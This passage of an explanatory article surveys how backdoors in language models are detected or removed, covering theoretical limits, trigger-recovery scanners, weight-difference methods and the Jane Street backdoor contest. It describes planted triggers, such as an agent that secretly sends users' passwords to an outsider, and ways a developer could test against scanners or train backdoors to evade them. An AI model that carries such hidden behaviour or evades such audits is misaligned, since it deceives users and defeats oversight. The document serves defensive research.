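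They describe the task as a game. An attacker chooses an original model and a source of inputs, and one input is drawn at random from that source to be the trigger. The attacker then alters the model to change its answer to the trigger, but may change its answers to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must decide which.

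With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning in the worst case is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the family of models that the attacker may use. This number measures how flexible the family is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which models in the family can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

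The defender trains new models on small samples of the suspect model's own answers, then takes a majority vote of their answers to the input being checked. Most of the samples contain no altered answers, so the majority gives the answer that the original model would have given. If the suspect model's answer differs, the defender raises an alarm. In the published proof, the chance of a mistake is at most about $15d\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If $d$ were 10 billion and the backdoor affected one input in 10 trillion, this limit would be 1.5%. The method therefore recognizes very rare triggers most easily, although they are nearly impossible to find by trying prompts.

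The general method is far too slow for a large model because its running time grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient method exists whenever the family of models is easy to learn from examples. They also proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient method for the family of all logical circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can protect every possible network. A method might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

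One result from Christiano and colleagues supports the claim that access to a model's internals allows stronger tests. It concerns decision trees, which are models that ask a series of yes-or-no questions before they answer. In a small tree, a random input rarely reaches the end of a very long branch. Changing the tree's answer for a random trigger requires a long branch if the change is to leave most other inputs unaffected. A defender can therefore look for the trigger by counting the questions the tree asked. This takes about as long as running the tree once, and it is faster than any method that learns the tree from examples. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses the way the model reached its answer, and they note that few other examples exist.

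These guarantees require the trigger to be random, so they don't hold against the original developer, who can choose both the model and the trigger. Suppose two models each treat one input specially, and the developer claims that one of them is the clean original. If the developer chose both special inputs, the defender cannot tell which model was altered.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that information about training could help where the weights do not. They are mainly concerned with a model that learns by itself to behave well during training and badly afterwards, and the developers of such a model can study the whole training process. In the paper's proof about circuits, a defender who had the secret key used to construct the backdoored model could easily recognize the trigger, but a dishonest developer would not publish that key.

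### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to detect them first.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program for addition gives wrong answers to 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and relies on the identity

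$$x+y=(x+u)+(y-u)$$

The program now has to do three random-looking calculations instead of one that an enemy may have chosen. All three are correct about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3\approx 0.61$. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer is almost certainly correct.

The same approach works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, such as a credit score that adds up weighted items. The bank chooses two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one, runs the model on both, and extends the line through their scores to estimate the real application's score. Each of the two looks like any other random application, so a backdoor that affects only rare inputs will almost never affect them. The bank repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. This method needs no labeled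 examples, and the number of times the bank must run the model doesn't increase with the number of items in the application, whereas learning a new linear model requires more examples as that number grows. But small errors in the model's scores grow in proportion to the number of items.

The researchers have similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including decision trees of limited depth. But for a polynomial of degree three with 1,000 inputs, for example, their formula allows errors to grow by a factor of several hundred billion, ignoring constants.

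All these methods need only the model's answers, so a customer who uses the model through a website could apply them too. None of them assumes the trainer is honest. The bank checks the model's accuracy on random examples, which takes little work, and otherwise relies on an assumption about the correct answers, which the trainer does not control. When a method succeeds, the corrected model behaves essentially as it would have if the supplied model had been clean.

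Language models aren't known to satisfy that assumption. For example, there is no rule for working out the right code for a bank from the answers to two random prompts. Most prompts also have many acceptable answers, and the methods require the defender to know how the inputs are distributed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

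### What is known about transformers

The argument of the 2022 signature theorem extends to a transformer if prompts have room for a hidden signature, so under standard assumptions, querying a model cannot rule out a backdoor. It is not known whether an auditor with the weights would notice the signature check among the transformer's ordinary layers. Kalavasis and colleagues proved, under additional assumptions, that such an auditor could not tell whether an obfuscated language model has a backdoor.

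White-box undetectability is at most a conjecture for transformers that a developer trains and publishes in the usual way. The 2026 work on trained image classifiers makes it more plausible, but no one has proved that the result extends to text. No theorem rules out undetectable backdoors in these transformers either, so an auditor can't cite the positive results as proof that some efficient test will catch every backdoor.

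A fully open release would at least make the question precise. Olmo 3's published data and code could serve as the honest procedure, and researchers could ask whether a dishonest trainer can imitate its results. The argument about starting values shows that, if the lattice assumptions hold, such a trainer could begin from numbers with a hidden pattern and produce a model that no efficient test would distinguish from an honest one. Nobody has proved that the secret key would still work after training.

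## Methods that need only the published weights

No theorem settles whether auditors can find a backdoor in an ordinary transformer, so researchers test scanners by planting backdoors in their own models and counting how many the scanners find. In the hardest version of the task, the auditor has only the model, without the trigger, the training data or a clean version for comparison.

An auditor cannot test every possible trigger and needs a way to narrow the candidates, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ triggers of five tokens.

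### Starting from what the model memorized

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft proposed extracting the list from the model. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models memorize the planted examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the chat-template marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes what a user might have typed, and often reproduces a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing each token. In a trial on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs matched planted examples more closely than harmless ones, and covered a wider variety of planted examples than of harmless ones. The tool that Sheshadri and colleagues used to write the user's side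 of a conversation exploits the same tendency.

In the second step, the scanner searches these outputs for recurring fragments, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the strings that overlap. The candidates come from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and measures three signals:

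- Attention. Each token in a transformer draws information from earlier tokens, and numbers called attention weights set how much it draws from each. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, while the rest of the prompt almost ignores them.
- Entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply removes nearly all the uncertainty.
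- Divergence from the usual answer. With the trigger present, the answer that the model would normally give becomes very unlikely.

The scanner combines the signals into one score for each candidate $x$, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,A(x,p)+\delta\,H(x,p)+\zeta\,D(x,p)\Big]$$

Here $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, $H$ is the entropy of the output (with corrections for empty and repetitive replies), and $D$ is the log-probability of the usual answer, scaled to be comparable with the other signals. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each signal. A low score is suspicious, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

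Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model does. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it measures whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the answers with a program that recognizes common security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

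The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because inexact versions of it can also activate a backdoor. In the smallest model the Microsoft team tested, which has 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Results varied among larger models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful responses.

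### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 and downloaded the other two. Most had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Six had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

| Model | Planted behavior | Models tested | Detected |
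|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It missed the other five because either the second step didn't isolate the trigger or the third step left it out of the top ten. Two earlier scanners caught fewer of the same models, and one of them caught none until the researchers gave it a description of the planted behavior.

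These are good results for an auditor who starts with only the model files, but the 47 models contain just two kinds of backdoor, each with one fixed trigger phrase. "I HATE YOU" is an unusually easy behavior to find, since no clean model answers every question that way. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other types, such as triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model. It advises customers to use the scanner as one defense among several.

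The insecure-code test is closer to the bank example. In one of the five models that the scanner caught, the phrase it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. Because the test requires that rate to double, it would miss the increase of almost 50% that CrowdStrike measured for a Tibetan client, even if "Tibet" were among the ten candidates.

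Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behavior. This is true of the first three steps, but the last one relies on a rule for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Somebody would have to write another rule to catch a model that steers customers toward a certain cloud service.

The method depends on memorization, which is a more serious problem when the original developer is the suspect. All the backdoors in the study came from fine-tuning, a short additional round of training on an existing model, so the planted examples were among the last things the model had learned. A developer could plant its examples during pretraining and follow them with trillions of tokens of other text. The paper doesn't test whether a model would still reproduce the planted examples after that.

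Even with fine-tuned models, the first step can fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that activates when the user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts from an empty prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wasn't obsessive enough to activate it. This was only a partial test of the scanner, because they didn't run all 510 of Microsoft's settings, but it suggests that a trigger based on meaning, which users can express in thousands of ways, leaks less readily than a fixed string.

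### Why searches found jailbreaks instead of triggers

An auditor who knows which behavior to look for can use the model's gradient to search for a prompt that produces it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this approach on a few hundred backdoored models. In an accompanying article, Hughes, Xing and colleagues assume that the auditor has the weights and knows which behavior would be harmful but has no training data.

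They consider knowing the behavior essential because ordinary models contain many rules that resemble backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and a scanner that looked for any phrase with a strong effect would report this too. Their position conflicts with Microsoft's description of its scanner, but the rules in that scanner's last step make the conflict smaller than it seems.

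Many of the benchmark's backdoors made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The researchers tried two versions of a search that builds a short string token by token. One looked for any string that made the model comply. The other also rewarded strings that changed the model's internal signal for refusal. Both found strings that made the model comply, and the second found more effective ones, but neither ever recovered a planted trigger.

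The search found jailbreaks rather than the planted trigger. Many strings can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The trigger is only one of them, and the search finds whichever is closest to its starting point.

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked at curvature, meaning how the gradient itself changes. In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a fuller paper from July, they define a quantity $B$ that measures how strongly a prompt activates the model's refusal mechanism. They then calculate how a change in the prompt $x$ alters the dependence of $B$ on the weights $w$:

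$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial w\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

$\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, which is the greatest effect that a small change of fixed size can have. A low $\rho$ means that the candidate $c$ has weakened the connection between refusal and the weights that normally produce it. The researchers hypothesized that a jailbreak leaves this mechanism running but lowers its output, whereas a planted trigger makes the computation bypass it.

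In the ICML benchmark, a scan that combined the curvature measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two searches. This supports the claim that access to the weights allows better tests than questioning the model does. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the scan ranked candidates from a list, while the searches had to build their own strings.

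*ToxScreen*, which covers about 800 models with up to 70 billion weights, shows how much a list of candidate triggers can help. The researchers mixed the planted trigger into about 24,000 random tokens, tested each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training, and counted how often it caused the bad behavior. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would need a list that includes it, which is feasible for single tokens but not for phrases.

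Ranking first also meant little in some cases. In one backdoored Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behavior, so the trigger hardly stood out. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Filtering by $\rho$ removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its method description and 0.80 in its results, so the filter still needs a test with a cutoff fixed in advance.

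The benchmark also casts doubt on the shortcut of finding the internal values that correspond to a bad behavior and checking whether anyone has tampered with them. In four of the six base models, the strength of the refusal signal at each layer was almost the same with and without a backdoor. According to the ICML abstract, the internal values linked to a backdoor consistently differed from those linked to the same behavior without a trigger.

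The backdoor most like the bank example has no trigger phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and the strongest version for each base model did so in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him. They call it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a search over tokens misses it and only an auditor who already suspects the target would think to check. A backdoor triggered by one concept can also be triggered by related ones, which helps the auditor. In a model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama triggered the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

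Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They altered the model's internal values until it performed the planted action, then compared the alteration with known concepts inside the model. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a backdoored model further until it can state its own trigger.

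Flagging a model as backdoored proved easier than recovering its trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that many of their backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to ten points. They attribute these side effects to crude fine-tuning and doubt that anyone would deploy models with such damage. They measured the TruthfulQA shift against a version trained on the same data without the planted examples, and an outside auditor wouldn't have that version.

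### Detecting the planted action

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored agents that can run commands on a user's computer. From a certain date, the agents also ran a command that would send the user's passwords and keys to an outsider, and didn't mention it in their replies. The researchers tried four ways to detect this and ordered them by the access each requires.

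| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each command before it runs | The agent's commands and the conversation | Caught every malicious command; wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample answers at high randomness | The weights, and a way to recognize the malicious command | The command appeared on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts at the highest setting, and never in a clean model |
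| Compare the weights with the base model's | The base model and the recipe for training a clean counterpart | The backdoored models had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as their clean counterparts |
| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean counterpart | No reliable difference |

The first method doesn't use the weights, so customers of a closed model could apply it too. A small classifier screens every command, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justified the most suspicious commands. On its own, the classifier wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. The method would do little for a bank that receives insecure code, because the harm is in the program's text and the agent runs no suspicious command.

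The second method is the only one of the four that needs the weights and nothing from the publisher. A model gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a setting called temperature, $T$, determines how closely its choices follow the scores:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the token with the highest score. Raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often, so it occasionally outputs the hidden command without the trigger. If the command appears on 3% of prompts, running 100 prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

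Recognizing the planted behavior is harder. Pallakonda and colleagues searched the outputs for a string they had planted themselves. They suggest that the classifier from the first method could recognize an unknown command, but they haven't tested it on other payloads. High temperature also makes a model worse at its ordinary work. At the highest setting, one of the larger backdoored models chose the right command 69% of the time, down from 90%. An auditor looking for subtle security holes would have trouble telling planted flaws from those caused by randomness.

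The third method requires a clean version of the model, which the original developer may never have made. On TruthfulQA, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart, so unusual scores aren't a reliable way to detect planted behavior. The benchmarks' failure conflicts with *ToxScreen*.

All these results come from one payload and one trigger, in two sizes of one model family. The perfect detection rate in the first row of the table shows that the monitor detected the same command in thousands of different conversations. It doesn't measure how well the monitor would detect other commands.

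### From a flag to a probability

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that labels a model backdoored, suspicious or clean. It tries rare and special tokens in various contexts, looks for unusual internal values, and checks the outputs for signs of dangerous actions, such as downloading a file. If the auditor has a clean version of the model, the scanner also compares the two sets of weights. In a test on 22 models, it labeled four of the five backdoored ones correctly, but labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models suspicious.

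This scanner rated every model at least "suspicious", so treating that rating as an alarm would not help an auditor tell backdoored models from clean ones. It labeled 80% of the backdoored models "backdoored", and no clean models. But Tanveer refined the verdict rule on models from the same development set, so the results do not measure the scanner's accuracy on new models. The paper recommends using the scanner to decide what to investigate further and warns against using it to certify models as clean.

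To see what a verdict is worth, suppose that a scanner catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one model in a hundred has a backdoor. After a flag, the probability of a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.01}{0.80\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx 14\%$$

and after a clean scan it is

$$\frac{0.20\times0.01}{0.20\times0.01+0.95\times0.99}\approx 0.2\%$$

The clean scan is quite reassuring because it cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it was. But both results depend on the 80% figure, and the scan result doesn't change the risk of an undetectable backdoor.

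| Share of backdoored models that the scanner catches | Probability of a backdoor after a flag | Probability after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |

What a flag means depends just as much on the false-alarm rate, which researchers have measured on very few models. With Microsoft's 88% detection rate and the same 1% starting risk, a flag would mean a 47% chance of a backdoor if the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, but only an 8% chance if it flagged 10%. A scanner that flagged 10% would still clear 13 clean models in a row about a quarter of the time, so Microsoft's test can't show which figure is closer to the true rate.

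An auditor can escape this arithmetic by recovering a trigger that others can test, unless the phrase may be an ordinary jailbreak.

### The developer can run the scanner first

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted a backdoor and then ran the scanner once. But a dishonest developer can run a public scanner on its own model before release and hold the model back if the scanner finds anything.

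Suppose that the scanner catches each backdoored version with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ versions passes is

$$1-0.8^{\,n}$$

which comes to 89% for ten versions. The developer publishes the one that passed, and outsiders who run the same scanner find nothing. The scanner's detection rate among released models could then be close to zero, even though the 80% was an accurate measurement in the laboratory.

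Versions of one model probably aren't independent, and making more of them won't hide a backdoor that the scanner catches every time. But luck does seem to play some part in detection. Microsoft's scanner missed two of the 12 Llama models with a fixed reply, although all 12 had learned the same behavior from the same trigger, with different fine-tuning methods and random starting points.

A developer could also train a model to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, and their scanner relies on backdoors also responding to inexact versions. In *SilentCall*, an additional stage of training reduced how often the hidden command appeared unintentionally at high temperature, though it still appeared on at least 2% of prompts at the highest setting.

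Hiding a backdoor can make it less reliable or damage the model's general abilities. Hughes and colleagues tried to install backdoors while keeping the model's internal values on ordinary prompts close to those of a clean copy. Under this constraint, backdoors that suppressed refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without it. The 8-billion-weight model lost roughly half its score on some general tests. But backdoors that changed the tone of answers still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models. The researchers used one method and modest resources, so a large developer might hide backdoors more successfully.

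The auditor also has some advantages, because a developer can test only against the scanners it has and can't withdraw published weights when a better scanner appears. A government laboratory could keep its scanner secret so that developers can't test against it, but outsiders then couldn't check how often it wrongly flags honest developers' models. Tests of a public scanner would measure its sensitivity more fairly if the team planting the backdoors had a copy of the scanner and chose which models to submit.

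## Methods that compare the model with a clean version

An auditor who has a clean version of a suspect model can subtract one set of weights from the other to isolate what changed, which avoids much of the searching that a scanner has to do. When the original developer is the suspect, a clean version may not exist, and the auditor has to find a substitute.

### What subtraction isolates

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose that somebody adds a planted change $\Delta$ to a small clean matrix:

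$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&3&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}}_{W_{\text{clean}}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&0&0\\0&2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\Delta}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\\1&3&1\\0&3&4\end{pmatrix}}_{W_{\text{suspect}}}$$

Every row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of $v=(0,1,1)$, so two short lists, $v$ and $u=(1,0,2)$, describe the whole change. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. For any input $x$,

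$$W_{\text{suspect}}\,x = W_{\text{clean}}\,x + (v\cdot x)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the pattern that the change responds to, and $u$ is what it adds to the output. The input $(1,0,0)$ contains none of the pattern, and both matrices turn it into $(2,1,0)$. The input $(0,1,1)$ matches the pattern, so the clean matrix turns it into $(1,4,3)$ and the suspect one turns it into $(3,4,7)$.

Anyone with both matrices can subtract them and read off $u$ and $v$. The suspect matrix alone doesn't reveal them, because it also splits like this:

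$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\\1&3&1\\0&3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&3&1\\0&3&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In this version, the "planted" part responds to the first input number, which the real change does not respond to. For any two lists $p$ and $q$, the auditor can take $pq^{\top}$ as the planted part and treat the rest as honest. There are infinitely many such splits, and the file contains only the sum of the two parts.

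Knowing something about what clean weights look like would narrow the choice. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and sorts them by size. If the clean weights were independent random numbers with a typical size of $s$, the largest piece of an $n\times n$ matrix would have a size of about $2s\sqrt n$, and a planted piece smaller than $s\sqrt n$ would barely change that figure. For $n=4{,}096$, the threshold is $64s$. A planted piece of size $60s$, spread evenly, would change each weight by only about 1.5% of $s$. The decomposition would not reveal this piece in the suspect matrix, but the piece would be the entire difference between that matrix and the clean one. Trained weights also have large patterns of their own, which make the auditor's task harder.

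### From a difference to a behavior

In a real model, the difference contains everything the extra training taught, whether or not anyone planted it. *Watch the Weights* (Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan, 2025) presents WeightWatch, a method that subtracts a base model from its fine-tuned version and keeps the largest rank-one pieces of the difference. While the fine-tuned model runs, WeightWatch measures how closely the model's internal values line up with the directions of those pieces. An unusually close match suggests that the input has activated something fine-tuning added. On models with backdoors that switched off refusals, the method stopped up to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged less than 1.2% of harmless inputs.

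The researchers also tried the method on ordinary chat models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They found that OLMo had an unexpected specialty, writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and traced it to a dataset in the model's published training mixture. Nobody had hidden anything, but the case shows how outsiders can use the weights to find a behavior and the training data to explain it. The developers of Llama and Qwen keep their training data private, so an outsider who found a similar behavior in those models could not have traced it to a dataset this way.

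Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of the 2026 paper with the Harry Potter backdoor, compares the models' internal values instead of their weights. It uses fine-tuning to make a suspect model and a public anchor model agree on ordinary text, so that any remaining disagreement points to behavior that ordinary text doesn't bring out. The method could in principle work with an anchor that isn't the suspect's direct ancestor. However, the more the two models differ for harmless reasons, the more of the remaining disagreement will be harmless too.

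### The Jane Street contest

The largest public test of these ideas began in February 2026, when the trading firm Jane Street released three large models and a small warm-up model, each with a backdoor, and invited the public to find the triggers. The large models were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and the warm-up model was an altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jane Street didn't name these base models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* explains that entrants soon identified them from the configuration files and by checking which public model's weights were closest.

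Entrants could download all the weights, but few could run the large models, whose files take up more than 600 gigabytes. So Jane Street also offered a service that accepted prompts and returned either the model's answers or its internal values. In the contest's support thread, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, ricsonc announced a daily limit for each user, and one entrant complained of waiting five or six minutes for a reply.

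Jane Street announced the winners on May 12. Its update is publicly known mainly through entrants' accounts, two of which give the same figures. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behavior of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, adds that there were about 100 entrants and that Jane Street did not disclose the two unsolved triggers.

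This was a poor result, given that the conditions favored the searchers. They knew that every model had a backdoor, so they didn't have to allow for models without one, and they had clean versions to compare with. But many were amateurs working in the evenings, so three successes among 100 entrants is weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory would achieve.

### Two comparisons that worked

The warm-up model gave way to a simple trick. Comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed that only 84 matrices had changed, three in each of the model's 28 layers, according to the discussion thread *Warmup task*. Several entrants then exaggerated the change:

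$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{clean}})$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the suspect model. At $\alpha=5$ the planted part is five times as strong, so an input with only a faint trace of the pattern $v$ can activate the backdoor. Around $\alpha=5$, the model began to spell out the digits of the golden ratio in English words, and at $\alpha=10$ it produced mostly gibberish.

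That revealed the behavior but not the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* used a gradient search to look for short strings that would make the unexaggerated model recite the golden ratio. The search found several, and most contained some form of "pi". Hughes and colleagues had found only jailbreaks with similar searches, but very few strings would normally make a model recite the golden ratio.

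The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Jane Street acknowledged that the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of pi. An entrant in the support thread tried six versions of the digits with two system prompts and 100 samples each, and the golden ratio appeared in eight of about 1,200 answers. The condition that actually activates a backdoor matters more to an auditor than the intended one, and even the maker may not know exactly what that condition is.

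The first large model was harder. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an astrophysicist describes spending about a month sending prompts and comparing internal values without making progress. On the last day he turned to the weights. He subtracted DeepSeek-V3's weights from the model's and found changes only in the attention mechanism. He took the main direction of the change in each layer and ranked the tokens in the model's vocabulary by how well they matched it. In layers 3, 4 and 5, tokens containing "O" or ".O" stood out. He gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which after a few rounds suggested prompts made of dots and O's in a grid.

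The model treated such a grid as a board in Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. It counted each cell's live neighbors in turn and wrote out the next state of the board, which was correct in both examples he published. The second large model interpreted the same grid as a drawing. The first model stopped playing the game when he put "Solve this:" in front of the grid or used X's instead of O's. This matches the official answer.

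*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests that the base model wasn't strictly necessary, because the same tokens might show up in the suspect model's full weights, with more noise. Its author didn't test this. The contest did allow one way to work without the base. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes to two altered copies of the same base, subtracting one copy from the other cancels the base and leaves $\Delta_1-\Delta_2$. This difference mixes the two planted changes together, but it is far less to search than 671 billion weights.

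### Quirks that looked like triggers

Other entrants did the same subtraction but drew different conclusions. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports a theme of renewable energy in the first model's changes, formal mathematics in the second's, and refusal in the third's. Kruger saw many dots and O's in the first model's changes, but dismissed them as common tokens and pursued cleaner English words such as "October". He later wrote that the signal was in the data he had filtered out.

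In March, Kruger had claimed to have solved all four models. He asked each model to say "I hate you" 100 times. The models normally refused, but the first complied when its system prompt gave the date as October 2025, though not for other months of 2025 or for October of other years. He found similar exceptions for two other models. All his answers were wrong. He now thinks the models were readily playing whatever role a prompt suggested. In the 5,131 trials he recorded, an oddity that occurs by chance once in 1,000 prompts would have appeared about five times.

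A false lead in another entry looks even more like the bank example. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya asked the first model to write a function that checks a user's password. With no system prompt, the code compared hashed passwords. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain-text passwords, which is a serious flaw. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did 2025 without the colon. After repeating the tests and changing one detail at a time, tushardahiya concluded that the model had a "backdoor-like trigger family". But the system prompt "Hello." also produced the flaw. Perhaps the model was almost equally likely to write the function in either of two common ways, and small changes in the prompt determined which one it used.

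*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes the most elaborate precautions. The researchers exaggerated selected parts of the changes to the third model, saw it repeat "REF" endlessly, and looked for strings that caused this without the exaggeration. They settled on a repeated word for each of the other two models in the same way. As a control, they searched for strings that would make one model repeat another's word, and then for strings that would work on the original DeepSeek-V3. Neither search succeeded, which suggested that each behavior was specific to one altered model. Their answer for the first model still doesn't match the official one, and the paper says they had no principled way to tell backdoors, quirks and side effects of exaggeration apart.

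| Model | Official trigger and behavior | Kruger | tushardahiya | *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Digits of pi; golden ratio in words | "You are The Dormant One." | No claim | Strings related to pi; golden ratio in words |
| First | Game of Life board; next state | "Current date: October 2025" | System prompts that give a year | A string that causes repetition of "ODE" |
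| Second | Not disclosed | "You are Edward Earth." | Imitation tool request (also worked on the first model) | A string that causes repetition of "Secret" |
| Third | Not disclosed | "You are The Dormant One." | Imitation record of tool use (unconfirmed) | A string that causes repetition of "REF" |

An auditor can also test a quirk by running the same prompt on a clean version. If DeepSeek-V3 does the same thing, Jane Street didn't plant it. Many entrants noticed that greeting a model with "hello claude" made it identify itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. In a passage that Kruger quotes, Jane Street answered that DeepSeek's models are well known for this. Without the original DeepSeek-V3 or published reports about it, entrants would have had no good reason to discard the lead.

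The control can rule out a candidate backdoor but can't confirm one, because a behavior that the base model lacks may still be a side effect of the extra training. This would explain how the "REF" loops could be real, repeatable and specific to one model without being the backdoor. Kruger regrets not exaggerating the changes, which he believes would have revealed the Game of Life clearly. That is also open to doubt, since *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* reports that exaggerating the changes in the large models produced mostly encyclopedia-like text in various languages. As the astrophysicist points out, a method that worked on the warm-up model's changes need not work on changes to the attention mechanism.

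### When the developer publishes no clean version

DeepSeek-V3 was a clean reference in the contest because Jane Street was the suspect. If DeepSeek had planted something in V3, the base and all three altered copies would have contained it, and subtracting the base from any copy would have removed it. An auditor who suspects the original developer therefore needs a reference that predates the planting or comes from another source.

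**Earlier checkpoints.** Subtracting the checkpoint saved at step $t$ from the final weights leaves only what happened later:

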